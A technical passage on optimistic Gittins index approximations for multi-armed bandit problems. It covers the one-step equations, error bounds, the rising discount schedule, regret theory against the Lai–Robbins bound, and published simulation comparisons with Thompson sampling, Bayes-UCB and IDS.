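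### The equation for beta beliefs

Other beta beliefs need the cumulative distribution function F of the beta distribution, where F_{a,b}(λ) is the probability that a Beta(a, b) variable is below λ. Multiplying the density of Beta(a, b) at r by r gives the density of Beta(a + 1, b) times the mean a/(a + b). The expected shortfall is therefore

E[(λ − R)⁺] = λF_{a,b}(λ) − a/(a + b) · F_{a+1,b}(λ),

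and the one-step equation becomes

λ = a/(a + b) · (1 − γF_{a+1,b}(λ)) + γλF_{a,b}(λ).

The 2022 article gives this form. The 2016 paper mistakenly prints 1 − F_{a,b}(λ) in the last term. For the untried arm at γ = 0.9, the misprinted equation gives 0.573, which cannot be an upper bound because it is far below the exact index.

### The equation for normal beliefs

If the belief about the mean is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (λ − μ)/σ be the distance of the payment above the mean in standard deviations. Let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected shortfall of a normal variable below λ is σ(zΦ(z) + φ(z)). The one-step equation is then μ + σz = μ + γσ(zΦ(z) + φ(z)), and both μ and σ drop out:

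z = γ(zΦ(z) + φ(z)).

The solution depends only on the discount factor γ. It is 0.90 at γ = 0.9 and 1.72 at γ = 0.99. For any normal belief, OGI(1) is the mean plus that many standard deviations, so the player needs to solve the equation only once for each discount factor.

The 2016 paper by Farias and Gutin has the sign inside Φ reversed, with (μ − λ)/σ instead of (λ − μ)/σ. For a belief with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and γ = 0.9, that version gives about 0.46 instead of 0.90.

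The one-step lower bound is the knowledge-gradient index, which Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook study in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016). It solves the same equation as the upper bound, with R replaced by the player's estimate of the mean after one more reward. For normal beliefs, that estimate is also normally distributed around μ, with a smaller standard deviation s, so the lower bound is μ + sz, with the same z.

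If the belief has precision n and each reward has precision τ, the ratio σ/s is √(1 + n/τ). For an arm with n = τ = 1 and mean 0, the exact index at γ = 0.9 lies between 0.64 and 0.90. If n is 100 instead, the bounds are 0.009 and 0.090, a factor of ten apart. One more reward tells the player little about an arm they have already observed a hundred times, so assuming that it reveals everything is very optimistic.

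An index made of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is an upper confidence bound, a common type of rule in bandit problems. Another reviewer of the paper by Farias and Gutin pointed out this resemblance after approximately solving the equation for a normal arm. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved that the exact index of a normal arm approaches the γ-quantile of the belief as γ approaches 1. The true mean is below this quantile with probability γ.

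For moderate discount factors, OGI(1) approximates the Gittins index better than the quantile does. At γ = 0.9, OGI(1) is 0.90 standard deviations above the mean and the quantile is 1.28. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 1.72 and 2.33. OGI(1) overestimates the index, and the quantile is even higher, so its error is larger.

### Solving the equation with Newton's method

The one-step equation rarely has a closed-form solution, but Newton's method solves it quickly. The method starts from a guess, follows the tangent of the function to the point where it crosses zero, and repeats from there. The function here is E[R] + γE[(λ − R)⁺] − λ. The derivative of E[(λ − R)⁺] with respect to λ is the probability that R is below λ, written F(λ), so each step is

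new λ = λ + (E[R] + γE[(λ − R)⁺] − λ) / (1 − γF(λ)).

For the untried arm at γ = 0.9, starting from the mean of 0.5, the successive guesses are 0.705, 0.756 and 0.760. Because the function is convex and decreasing, a search that starts at the mean approaches the solution from below. Farias and Gutin used ten steps per index in their experiments.

### Looking further ahead

For K greater than 1, the player must also decide after each result whether to go on. With K = 2 and the untried arm at γ = 0.9, a first success leads to Beta(2, 1). From there, one more pull followed by full information is worth

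10 × (2/3 − λ) + 9 × λ³/3.

The first term is the value of pulling forever. The second is the value of being able to retire if the true rate turns out to be below λ. After a first failure it is better to retire. The value of the first pull is therefore

0.5 − λ + 0.9 × 0.5 × (6.667 − 10λ + 3λ³) = 3.5 − 5.5λ + 1.35λ³,

which is zero at λ = 0.733. Without the cubic term, this is the equation for the truncated index with N = 1, whose solution is 0.636.

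The program works the same way for larger K. A success-or-failure arm can reach K(K + 1)/2 beliefs before the Kth pull, which is 15 for K = 5. The program computes the one-step value at each belief possible just before the Kth pull, works backwards to the start, and repeats this for each λ in a bisection. Farias and Gutin give a running time of O(K²) for each λ. The bisection can start with the truncated index as its lower end and OGI(1) as its upper end.

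The recursion in the appendix of the 2022 article needs correcting before anyone programs it. It should compare the discounted value of continuing with λ/(1 − γ), the value of receiving λ forever, instead of with λ.

The exact index must lie between the truncated and optimistic indices of the same depth. For the untried arm at γ = 0.9, the intervals are as follows.

| Depth | Truncated index | Optimistic index | Width |
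|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.760 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.697 | 0.715 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.014 |

The exact index is 0.703. The optimistic index is closer to it at depth 1, and the truncated index is closer from depth 2 onwards. Farias and Gutin report 0.721 for K = 3, but the recursion gives 0.720.

A player who only has to choose an arm can often stop before the interval is narrow. Take the three treatments from the first section: an untried one, one with four successes and two failures, and an old one known to work 65% of the time. At depth 1, the interval for the second treatment is 0.660 to 0.763, entirely above 0.65, so it is certainly better to try than the old one. The lower end of the untried treatment's interval is 0.636 at depth 1 and 0.681 at depth 2, so two pulls of lookahead are enough to show that it is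 also better to try than the old one. The two newer treatments have indices of 0.703 and 0.700, and finding which is higher takes a much deeper lookahead.

### How fast the interval narrows

In their convergence proof, Farias and Gutin show that the optimistic value of pulling exceeds the exact value by at most γᴷE|R|/(1 − γ). As with the truncated index, the same bound applies to the error of the index. For the untried arm at γ = 0.9 and K = 5, the bound is 2.95 and the actual error is 0.009.

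A better bound comes from comparing the two end values directly. The gap between E[(R − λ)⁺] and (E[R] − λ)⁺ is largest when λ equals the mean, and even there it is at most half the standard deviation of the belief. The interval's width is therefore at most

γᴷ/(1 − γ) × half the largest standard deviation the belief can have after K pulls.

After 20 pulls of the initially untried arm, the standard deviation is at most 0.104. At γ = 0.9, the width is then at most 0.063, less than half the earlier bound of 0.14 for the truncated index alone.

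### Published accuracy

Farias and Gutin tabulated OGI(1), OGI(3), OGI(5) and the exact index for 16 beta beliefs, with a and b each from 1 to 4, at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95. These are some of their values for γ = 0.9.

| Belief | OGI(1) | OGI(3) | OGI(5) | Exact | Error of OGI(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 8% |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.571 | 0.522 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 14% |
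| Beta(1, 4) | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 24% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.702 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.635 | 11% |
| Beta(4, 4) | 0.651 | 0.607 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 12% |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.916 | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.872 | 5% |

In the text, Farias and Gutin put the error at around 15% for K = 1 and around 4% for K = 3. Their tables show a slightly lower average error for K = 1, about 12% at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95. For K = 3 the average is 4% at γ = 0.9 and 5% at γ = 0.95, and for K = 5 it is 2% and 3%, respectively.

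The error is largest for arms with poor records and smallest for arms with good ones, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because they are relative to the index. OGI(1) is too high by 0.072 for Beta(1, 4), whose index is 0.302, and by 0.044 for Beta(4, 1), whose index is 0.872. The two errors are similar relative to the value of learning about the arm, which is the amount by which the index exceeds the mean. OGI(1) overstates this amount by 71% for Beta(1, 4) and by 61% for Beta(4, 1).

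Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, the average error of OGI(1) rises slightly, from 0.065 to 0.069, and the errors of OGI(3) and OGI(5) grow by larger proportions. One reviewer expected the one-step index to be close when the discount factor is high, because the player can then identify a good arm within a negligible part of the effective horizon. The untried arm fits this expectation, with an error that falls from 0.057 at γ = 0.9 to 0.039 at γ = 0.99, but the tables as a whole do not.

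The tables also cover only beliefs based on few observations, and the one-step assumption becomes less realistic as evidence accumulates. For Beta(10, 10) at γ = 0.9, OGI(1) is about 0.60 and the exact index is 0.537. For Beta(100, 100), the values are 0.532 and 0.504, so the error is only 5% of the index, but OGI(1) overstates the value of learning about eightfold. The one-step lower bound is much closer to the exact index for a well-known arm, at 0.502 for Beta(100, 100). The midpoint of the depth-1 interval is therefore a good estimate for the untried arm, at 0.698, but a poor one for Beta(100, 100), at 0.517.

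The approximation error depends on the evidence behind each arm, so it can change the arms' order. At γ = 0.9, the untried treatment should rank just above the one with four successes and two failures. But OGI(1) gives them 0.760 and 0.763 respectively, and OGI(3) gives 0.720 and 0.723, so the player would choose the wrong treatment either way. The one-step truncated index also puts them in the wrong order, at 0.636 and 0.660. It makes a worse mistake by ranking the old treatment above the untried one, whose exact index is higher by 0.053. The optimistic index still ranks the old treatment last.

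## How much reward an inaccurate index loses

A player uses the index only to choose an arm, so an error is harmless unless it changes the choice. OGI(1) can be 24% too high for an arm with a poor record, but a player who uses it doesn't lose 24% of their reward.

### From index errors to wrong choices

Adding 0.05 to every estimate does not change which arm is played, because the arms stay in the same order. But Scully and Terenin's strong form of the index theorem implies that a wrong choice always loses some reward.

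Suppose every estimate is at least as high as the exact index ν and at most ε higher. The player picks the arm with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the highest exact index, because the arm with that index isn't underestimated. The chosen arm's exact index is at most ε below its estimate, so it is at most ε below the highest exact index. If the estimates can be off by ε in either direction, the chosen arm's index can be up to 2ε below the highest. In general, this gap is at most the largest error minus the smallest, with underestimates counted as negative.

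Katehakis and Derman suggest avoiding wrong choices by refining the bounds on each index until the intervals of different arms no longer overlap. The refinement never ends when two indices are equal, but the choice between those arms then doesn't matter.

### Glazebrook's bound

Katehakis and Veinott showed in 1987 that small errors do little harm. Edwards quotes their conclusion that "an approximate largest-index rule yields an approximate optimal policy". Kevin Glazebrook had already published a bound in 1982, in *On the evaluation of sub-optimal strategies for families of alternative bandit processes*. As Baas and colleagues restate it, for any stationary policy,

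lost reward ≤ E[ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … ] / (1 − γ),

where g_t is the gap in round t between the highest exact index and the exact index of the arm the policy pulls. The expected value is over the course of play under that policy. If the gap never exceeds ε, the sum in brackets is at most ε/(1 − γ), and the lost reward is at most ε/(1 − γ)².

The bound has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) because one wrong pull can reduce the total reward by much more than the gap between the indices. A player who gives up at most ε of index in each round can therefore lose more than ε/(1 − γ) in total.

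Suppose the highest index is 0.80 and the player pulls an arm with an index of 0.75. If every pull of that arm, in this round and all later ones, earned a subsidy of 0.05, its index would rise to 0.80 and pulling it would be optimal. The subsidized problem is worth at least as much as the original, and the discounted subsidies add up to at most 0.05/(1 − γ), or 0.5 at γ = 0.9. Pulling the arm once and playing optimally afterwards is therefore at most 0.5 worse than playing optimally throughout. Adding up these one-pull losses over all rounds, with discounting, gives Glazebrook's bound.

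A simple example reaches the bound exactly. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of arms that give a reward of 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull. At γ = 0.9, a fresh arm has an index of 0.9, because a player who keeps pulling it earns a discounted reward of 9 over 10 units of discounted time. After one pull, its index is 1. The best plan is to pull one arm forever, which earns a total discounted reward of 9.

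A player who overestimates fresh arms by slightly more than 0.1 will instead take a new one every round and never earn anything. The gap between the indices is 0 in the first round and 0.1 in every later round, so its discounted sum is 0.9, and the loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9. With only three arms, the player runs out of fresh ones after three rounds and loses 1.71, still more than the 1 that a single factor would allow.

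The loss is so large because the index of a fresh arm is calculated on the assumption that the player will keep pulling it. This player takes the initial loss on each arm and abandons it just before it would yield a gain.

Later work extended these results to other problems. Fay and Walrand's *On approximately optimal index strategies for generalised arm problems* (1991) analyses nearly optimal strategies for a wider class of bandit problems, with applications to research planning and scheduling. *Reflections on a new approach to Gittins indexation* uses closed formulas for a policy's total return to derive further index-based bounds for several models of resource allocation.

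### How accurate the indices must be

A guarantee on the reward requires very accurate indices. If the estimates may be off in either direction and the player is willing to lose at most L in reward, each index must be within (1 − γ)²L/2 of its exact value. For L = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error can be at most 0.0005.

Baas and colleagues apply this reasoning to indices estimated by random sampling. They require each estimate to be within (1 − γ)²L/4 of the true index, half the error allowed above, with high probability. The other half of the permitted loss covers the rare cases in which an estimate misses this bound. The required probability therefore rises with the number of arms and with how large the error in those cases could be.

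Edwards's calibration method can meet such requirements. Bisection to an accuracy of 0.0001 leaves an interval of that width. The player uses its midpoint, so the errors have a spread of at most 0.0001 if the lookahead is deep enough. The table below compares the resulting bound with those for OGI(1). The last column gives 1/(1 − γ), the most any player could earn when each reward is at most 1.

| Source of error | γ | Largest gap | Bound on loss | Largest possible reward |
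|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection to 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Bisection to 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 |
| OGI(1), spread of errors | 0.9 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 10 |
| OGI(1), largest error | 0.9 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 10 |
| OGI(1), untried arm's error | 0.99 | 0.039 | 390 | 100 |

The two rows for OGI(1) at γ = 0.9 use the 16 beliefs that Farias and Gutin tabulated. OGI(1)'s errors on these beliefs range from 0.044 for Beta(4, 1) to 0.075 for Beta(2, 3), a spread of 0.031. Using the spread instead of the largest error reduces the bound from 7.5 to 3.1.

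But the lower figure is guaranteed only while every arm stays within the table, and four successes in a row can take an untried arm out of it. The error also shrinks as evidence accumulates, to 0.028 for Beta(100, 100), and is zero for an arm with a known success rate. Over a whole course of play, the errors therefore range from almost zero to at least 0.075, and their spread is no smaller than the largest error. The higher bound is the realistic one, and it is weak because it allows a loss of 7.5 out of a possible 10.

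### Does OGI(1) rank the arms correctly?

At γ = 0.9, OGI(1) puts all 120 pairs of the table's 16 beliefs in the same order as the exact index. The closest pair is Beta(3, 4) and Beta(2, 3), whose exact indices are 0.518 and 0.516. OGI(1) gives them 0.592 and 0.591. At γ = 0.95, OGI(1) produces one tie at three decimals, giving both Beta(1, 2) and Beta(3, 4) an index of 0.637.

Errors of this size do not change the ranking because beliefs with similar indices tend to have similar errors. The errors differ most between Beta(4, 1) and Beta(2, 3), by 0.031, but the exact indices of these beliefs are 0.872 and 0.516, too far apart for that difference to reverse their order.

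OGI(1) doesn't always rank beliefs correctly. The table covers only sixteen beliefs, each based on a handful of observations. Beta(5, 3), the doctor's second treatment, lies just outside it, and OGI(1) wrongly ranks that treatment above the untried one.

By the subsidy argument, making this mistake on one pull loses at most the difference between the two exact indices, expressed as total discounted rewards. The indices are 7.028 and 6.996, so the loss is at most 0.032 of a success.

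Errors in the index are a more serious problem when one arm's success rate is known, because that arm's index has no error to offset the error in the other's. If the old treatment works 72% of the time, the doctor should prefer it to the untried one, whose exact index is 0.703. OGI(1) gives the untried treatment an index of 0.760, so a doctor who follows it tries that treatment first.

### Why the real loss is smaller

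Glazebrook's bound allows for the worst possible arms, and success-or-failure arms have much less delayed reward to lose than the arms in the example above. A fresh arm in that example has a mean of 0 and an index of 0.9, whereas the untried treatment has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.703. OGI(1) also rises after every success, because a success makes high success rates more likely. A player who uses it will therefore stay with an arm that has just succeeded, as the exact index requires.

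Suppose a doctor can choose only between an untried treatment and an old one that works 65% of the time. The one-step truncated index of the untried treatment is 0.636, so a doctor who relies on it will never try that treatment. Using the old treatment teaches the doctor nothing, so the same comparison comes up for every patient and the mistake is never corrected. The gap between the exact indices is 0.053 in every round, and Glazebrook's bound on the lost reward is 5.3.

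The actual loss is the value of being able to try the new treatment and go back to the old one. Truncated and optimistic calculations with six pulls of lookahead put it between 0.18 and 0.21 successes, or about 3% of the 6.5 that the old treatment provides. A single factor of 1/(1 − γ) is enough to bound the loss in this case, because trying the new treatment would be worth nothing extra if the old one worked 70.3% of the time, and each percentage point below that can add at most a tenth of a success.

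In the second case, the old treatment works 75% of the time. The doctor should stay with it, but OGI(1) is 0.760 for the untried treatment, so the doctor tries that one. If every later choice is correct, this mistake loses between 0.13 and 0.16 of a success, while the one-pull bound is 0.47. A doctor who keeps using OGI(1) may make further mistakes. For example, after two successes and a failure, the exact index is 0.707, so the doctor should return to the old treatment, but OGI(1) is 0.771, so the doctor continues with the new one.

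When an arm's index is too high, the error tends to shrink eventually because the player pulls the arm more often and each pull adds evidence. An underestimated arm may never get the pull that would reveal the mistake. This is a reason to prefer an index that is slightly too high to one that is too low by the same amount, although the extra pulls lose some reward.

Small errors cause wrong choices only between arms with similar indices, so the loss should shrink faster than the error. If the indices of competing arms are spread out fairly evenly, halving the error halves both the number of wrong choices and the reward lost on each, so the total loss falls to about a quarter. Glazebrook's bound only halves, because it allows for a wrong choice in every round.

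### Discount factors close to 1

The bound becomes less useful as γ approaches 1, because it grows as 1/(1 − γ)² while the largest possible total reward grows only as 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore informative only if the gap is smaller than 1 − γ. OGI(1) narrowly meets this condition at γ = 0.9, with a largest tabulated error of 0.075. At γ = 0.99, the gap would have to be below 0.01, but the error for the untried arm alone is 0.039, which gives a bound of 390, almost four times the largest possible total reward.

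Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the largest possible reward requires the spread of the errors to be at most 0.01 × (1 − γ). That is 0.001 at γ = 0.9, 0.0001 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00001 at γ = 0.999. Bisection can supply the extra decimal places with little extra computation, but the lookahead must also be deeper.

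## Optimistic indices when the number of rounds is unknown

Choosing a discount factor γ means choosing a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, but often nobody knows how long a problem will last. A website that tests several page designs may have a thousand visitors or a million. The usual aim is then a rule whose undiscounted regret stays small however long play continues. An index with a fixed γ cannot achieve this, so Farias and Gutin combined OGI with a discount factor that rises each round.

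### Why a fixed discount factor fails

Suppose the doctor's old treatment works 75% of the time and γ is 0.9. The untried treatment has an index of 0.703, so the doctor uses the old one for every patient. If the new treatment would have worked 85% of the time, the doctor loses on average 0.1 successes per patient, or 100 over 1,000 patients. Averaged over the flat prior, the loss is about 0.031 successes per patient, so the total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients.

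With a higher γ, the same problem arises when the old treatment is better. At γ = 0.99 the untried treatment has an index of 0.870, so the doctor would try it against an old treatment that works 75% of the time, but not against one that works 90% of the time. Farias and Gutin prove that every fixed γ has such a case. In their example, one arm is known to succeed half the time, and the belief about the other is Beta(c, c + 1). As c shrinks towards 0, this belief concentrates near a success rate of 0. When c is small enough, even a player who would learn the true rate after one pull prefers the known arm, so the index rule prefers it too. If the second arm's true rate θ is above 1/2, the rule loses θ − 1/2 in every round.

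The same thing can happen when both arms are uncertain. A few unlucky results can push the better arm's index below the other's, and the player may then never pull the better arm again.

All of this is consistent with the Gittins index theorem. At γ = 0.9, the hundredth patient has about 0.003% of the first patient's weight, so losses that far ahead barely affect the discounted total.

### The doubling trick

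The standard way to handle an unknown horizon is the doubling trick. The player runs a rule designed for a known horizon, first for a fixed number of rounds, then for twice as many, then for four times as many, and so on. The assumed horizon is then always comparable to the number of rounds already played.

In its usual form, the doubling trick discards everything the player has learned each time it restarts. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed how this affects regret. If the original rule's regret grows as √T, the restarts multiply the guarantee by a constant, about 3.4. If it grows only as log T, doubling the horizon at each restart makes it grow at least as fast as (log T)². This is because each episode adds regret proportional to the logarithm of its length, and the number of episodes also grows as log T. With episodes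 of 2, 4, 8 and so on, a million rounds contain about 19 episodes, and the logarithms of their lengths add up to nearly ten times the logarithm of a million.

Episodes that grow much faster avoid this. If each horizon is the square of the one before, its logarithm doubles each time, so the sum of the logarithms is only a constant multiple of the last one. This matters for rules that have logarithmic regret for a known horizon, such as the one in Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). But Farias and Gutin point out that in Besson and Kaufmann's experiments the restarted version did up to almost ten times worse than a basic upper-confidence-bound rule.

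### Raising the discount factor

Farias and Gutin keep the doubling of the horizon but drop the restarts. Their first version sets the effective horizon to the largest power of 2 that does not exceed the current round t, and the player never resets its beliefs.

Farias and Gutin bound the index rule's Bayesian regret in three steps. First, with an effective horizon of H rounds, the rule is optimal for a problem that ends at random after H rounds on average, so it does at least as well there as any other rule, including one by Tze Leung Lai whose regret is known to be low. Second, its regret over exactly H rounds is at most four times its regret over the random horizon. Third, adding up the episodes gives a bound of order (log T)⁴. Their 2016 paper stated (log T)³, but the fuller proof in the 2022 article doesn't support that. Lai showed that the best achievable Bayesian regret grows as (log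 T)², and the 2016 paper attributed the gap between its bound and this rate to the analysis, not to the rule.

The final algorithm replaces the steps with a smooth schedule. In round t, the player computes OGI(K) for every arm with

γ_t = 1 − 1/t

and pulls the arm with the highest index. The effective horizon in round t is t, as if the player always expected to continue for as long again as they have already played. A variant, γ_t = 1 − 1/(t + α), starts with a longer horizon and so explores more in the early rounds.

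With this schedule, γ/(1 − γ) is t − 1, and the one-step equation becomes

λ − E[R] = (t − 1) · E[(R − λ)⁺].

The player values learning an arm's true mean more as the game goes on. For an untried success-or-failure arm, OGI(1) equals 1/(1 + 1/√t), which is 0.760 in round 10, 0.909 in round 100 and 0.969 in round 1,000. An arm's index now rises while the player ignores it, so the player never abandons an arm for good.

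The doctor with the old 75% treatment therefore tries the new one for the first time in round 10. If it fails, its index falls below 0.75 and stays there until round 82. After a second failure the doctor waits until round 514, and after a third until round 2,818. The waiting times grow by a factor that approaches 4, so if the new treatment never works, the doctor has used it about log t/log 4 times after t rounds.

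The price of the changing γ is that the player must recompute every index in every round, so the calculation has to be cheap.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Logarithmic growth is the best that any generally reliable rule can achieve. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, when one arm is uniquely best,

lim inf Regret(T)/log T ≥ sum over the other arms of (θ* − θᵢ)/d(θᵢ, θ*),

where θ* is the best arm's success rate and θᵢ is that of arm i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d measures how fast results from one arm rule out another success rate. For success-or-failure rewards it is

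d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The logarithm arises because a player must check whether an arm that looks worse might be the best. After n pulls, the chance that an arm with rate θ* would produce results typical of rate θᵢ is roughly e^(−n·d). A wrong conclusion could lead to a loss in each of the T rounds, so the player needs to reduce this chance to about 1/T, which takes about (log T)/d pulls.

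For two untested treatments that work 65% and 50% of the time, d is 0.047. The worse treatment must get about 21 log T patients, which is roughly 147 out of 1,000 or 293 out of a million. The regret is about 22 successes for 1,000 patients and 44 for a million. These are rough guides, because the theorem concerns the limit as T grows.

The bound applies only to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T for every set of success rates. The 2016 paper by Farias and Gutin includes this condition, but the 2022 article omits it. The bound is false without it, because a rule that always pulls the first arm has no regret when that arm is best.

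### The regret theorem for OGI

The main theorem of Farias and Gutin is that OGI with γ_t = 1 − 1/t matches this bound for success-or-failure arms if the player starts from the flat belief Beta(1, 1). For any lookahead K, any ε > 0 and any fixed success rates strictly between 0 and 1, the regret for large enough T is at most

(1 + ε)² × (the Lai–Robbins sum) × log T + C,

where C depends on ε, K and the success rates but not on T. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the leading term is the best possible. The 2016 paper proved this only for K = 1.

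The proof counts the pulls of one worse arm, with rate θ₂, when the best arm has rate θ₁. It picks a threshold η between the two rates and sets aside the worse arm's first (1 + ε)² log T/d(θ₂, θ₁) pulls. Any later pull happens either because the best arm's index is below η or because the worse arm's index is still at least η after that many pulls. Each of these happens only a bounded number of times on average.

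By the one-step equation, the best arm's OGI(1) is below η only if the expected improvement over η is less than 1/t. The player must then be almost certain, wrongly, that the best arm is worse than η. Fewer than about log t pulls cannot create such certainty, even if they all fail. With more pulls, the results would have to be very misleading, and the probability of this falls faster than 1/t, fast enough that its sum over all rounds is finite. A proof by induction extends this from K = 1 to larger K.

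For the worse arm, it is enough to consider K = 1, because OGI(K) never increases with K. If the arm's record over its allotted pulls roughly matches its true rate, its expected improvement over η is too small for the index to reach η within T rounds. The probability of a misleadingly good record falls exponentially with the number of pulls.

The theorem is about very long games. In the example with rates of 0.65 and 0.5, setting ε to 0.1 puts the leading term within 21% of the Lai–Robbins bound, but the proof then requires more than 100 billion rounds. The theorem also covers only success-or-failure rewards. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the player can toss a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward and record the result as a success or failure. Regret still grows at most as log T, but without the optimal constant.

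### Exact indices remain unproved

The theorem holds for every finite K, and OGI(K) approaches the exact index as K grows. This suggests that the theorem also holds for exact Gittins indices, which Farias and Gutin conjecture but do not prove. The part about the worse arm carries over, because the exact index is never above OGI(1). It is harder to show that the best arm is rarely underestimated. The induction weakens its bound a little with each extra step of lookahead, so its constants depend on K and give no bound in the limit.

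No later proof seems to have appeared. Russo's result that the index of a normal arm approaches a quantile of the belief as γ approaches 1 makes the conjecture plausible. With γ_t = 1 − 1/t, that is the 1 − 1/t quantile, and Bayes-UCB pulls the arm for which this quantile is highest. But Russo holds the belief fixed, whereas here the beliefs change along with γ. Russo lists a limit that holds uniformly across beliefs as an open problem and considers it important for analysing the regret of Gittins rules.

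### Simulations with ten arms

Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB also match the Lai–Robbins bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer OGI to them, and any difference has to appear in games of realistic length. Farias and Gutin simulated ten arms over 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 trials for each algorithm and α = 100 throughout. One test drew success rates from a flat prior, and the other used normal rewards with variance 1 and means drawn from a standard normal distribution. The other algorithms included information-directed sampling (IDS), which weighs the expected regret of each choice against how much it would reveal about which arm is best.

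| Algorithm | Regret, success-or-failure | CPU seconds per trial | Regret, normal | CPU seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGI(1) | 18.12 | 0.19 | 49.19 | 0.02 |
| OGI(3) | 18.00 | 0.89 | not tested | not tested |
| Near-exact Gittins index | 17.52 | hours | 47.64 | 0.01 |
| IDS | 19.03 | 8.11 | 55.83 | 11.18 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.71 | 0.05 | 60.30 | 0.02 |
| Thompson sampling | 27.39 | 0.01 | 67.40 | 0.01 |

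The near-exact index for normal rewards is fast because it comes from a closed-form approximation.

With success-or-failure rewards, the three Gittins-type rules have standard errors of about 0.65, too large to distinguish them. OGI(1) has index errors of around 12%, yet it loses at most a fraction of a success compared with near-exact indices that take hours to compute. It beats Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB by many standard errors, but it beats IDS by only 0.9 of a success. IDS has lower regret than OGI(1) at all three quartiles, with a median of 14.06 against 15.08, so its higher average regret must come from a few very bad trials.

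With normal rewards, OGI(1) has 12% less regret than IDS, 18% less than Bayes-UCB and 27% less than Thompson sampling. It takes about as long to run as Thompson sampling and is more than 500 times faster than IDS.

### An independent test

In *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019) ran OGI(1) as a benchmark for their own algorithms. They used 20,000 samples and the plain schedule γ_t = 1 − 1/t.

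| Test | OGI(1) | IDS | Bayes-UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 success-or-failure arms, 200 rounds | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.72 | 3.45 |
| 10 success-or-failure arms, 500 rounds | 15.04 | 14.67 | 17.77 | 23.59 |
| 2 normal arms, 200 rounds | 5.57 | 5.58 | 6.16 | 7.47 |
| 10 normal arms, 500 rounds | 49.63 | 46.41 | 51.40 | 58.28 |

OGI(1) again beats Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB, but it only ties with IDS on two arms and loses to it on ten. The problem with two success-or-failure arms is small enough to solve exactly, and the lowest possible regret is 2.24. OGI(1) therefore gets only 0.19 fewer successes than the optimum, out of about 131.

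The two sets of results for ten normal arms suggest that α matters. Thompson sampling, IDS and Bayes-UCB each have about 9 more regret in the 1,000-round test than in the 500-round one, as expected in a longer game, but OGI(1) has slightly less, probably because α = 100 improved its results in the longer test. With α = 0, the effective horizon is at most ten rounds during the first ten pulls, which is short for a player who has ten untried arms to compare. Farias and Gutin describe the choice of α as a minor matter, but in 2016 they compared only the values 50, 100 and 150, which gives little evidence about α = 0.

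Min and colleagues also tested five normal arms whose rewards had standard deviations from 0.1 to 10, and IDS did better than OGI(1). One pull of the least noisy arm gives its mean to within about 0.1, while the noisiest arm needs 10,000 pulls for the same precision. OGI(1) is computed as if a single pull revealed any arm's mean, so it pulls arms even when it can learn almost nothing about them in the time available.

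### More arms, and several pulls at once

In their largest test, Farias and Gutin simulated 100 success-or-failure arms for a million rounds and averaged over 5,000 trials. They had to leave out IDS because its time per decision grows with the square of the number of arms. OGI(1) had a regret of 287.1, compared with 347.7 for Thompson sampling and 380.7 for Bayes-UCB. Its percentage advantage over Thompson sampling must eventually disappear, because both rules match the Lai–Robbins bound, but it shrank only from 18.9% after 200,000 rounds to 17.4% after a million. Over the same period, the gap in regret grew from 54 to 61 successes. That is small next to the roughly 990,000 successes the best arm would provide, so the choice of algorithm matters here only if each success is valuable.

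Another test had six success-or-failure arms and allowed three pulls per round for 250 rounds. The Gittins index theorem does not cover simultaneous pulls, but a natural heuristic is to pull the three arms with the highest indices.

| Algorithm | Regret | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|
| OGI, K = 1 | 11.13 | 14 |
| OGI, K = 2 | 11.29 | 1,122 |
| OGI, K = 3 | 10.93 | 2,197 |
| OGI, K = 4 | 11.07 | 4,107 |
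| IDS | 10.97 | 54 |
| Thompson sampling | 15.23 | 2 |

Increasing K from 1 to 4 multiplied the CPU time by almost 300 and changed the regret by less than its standard error of about 0.15. Most of the increase in CPU time comes between K = 1 and K = 2, where the program switches from Newton's method on one equation to dynamic programming. OGI(1) did about as well as IDS in a quarter of the time.

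### What a known horizon is worth

The rising schedule has to work for any number of rounds, so it should perform somewhat worse than a rule designed for a known T. Farias and Gutin measured this difference by running OGI(1) with fixed discount factors on the same two ten-arm problems, each lasting 1,000 rounds.

| Discount factor | Regret, success-or-failure | Regret, normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, 1 − 1/(100 + t) | 18.12 | 49.19 |
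| Fixed, effective horizon 1,000 | 16.52 | 49.61 |
| Fixed, effective horizon 100 | 18.69 | 60.72 |
| Fixed, effective horizon 10,000 | 20.14 | 59.09 |
| Zero (always the highest mean) | 56.32 | 167.16 |

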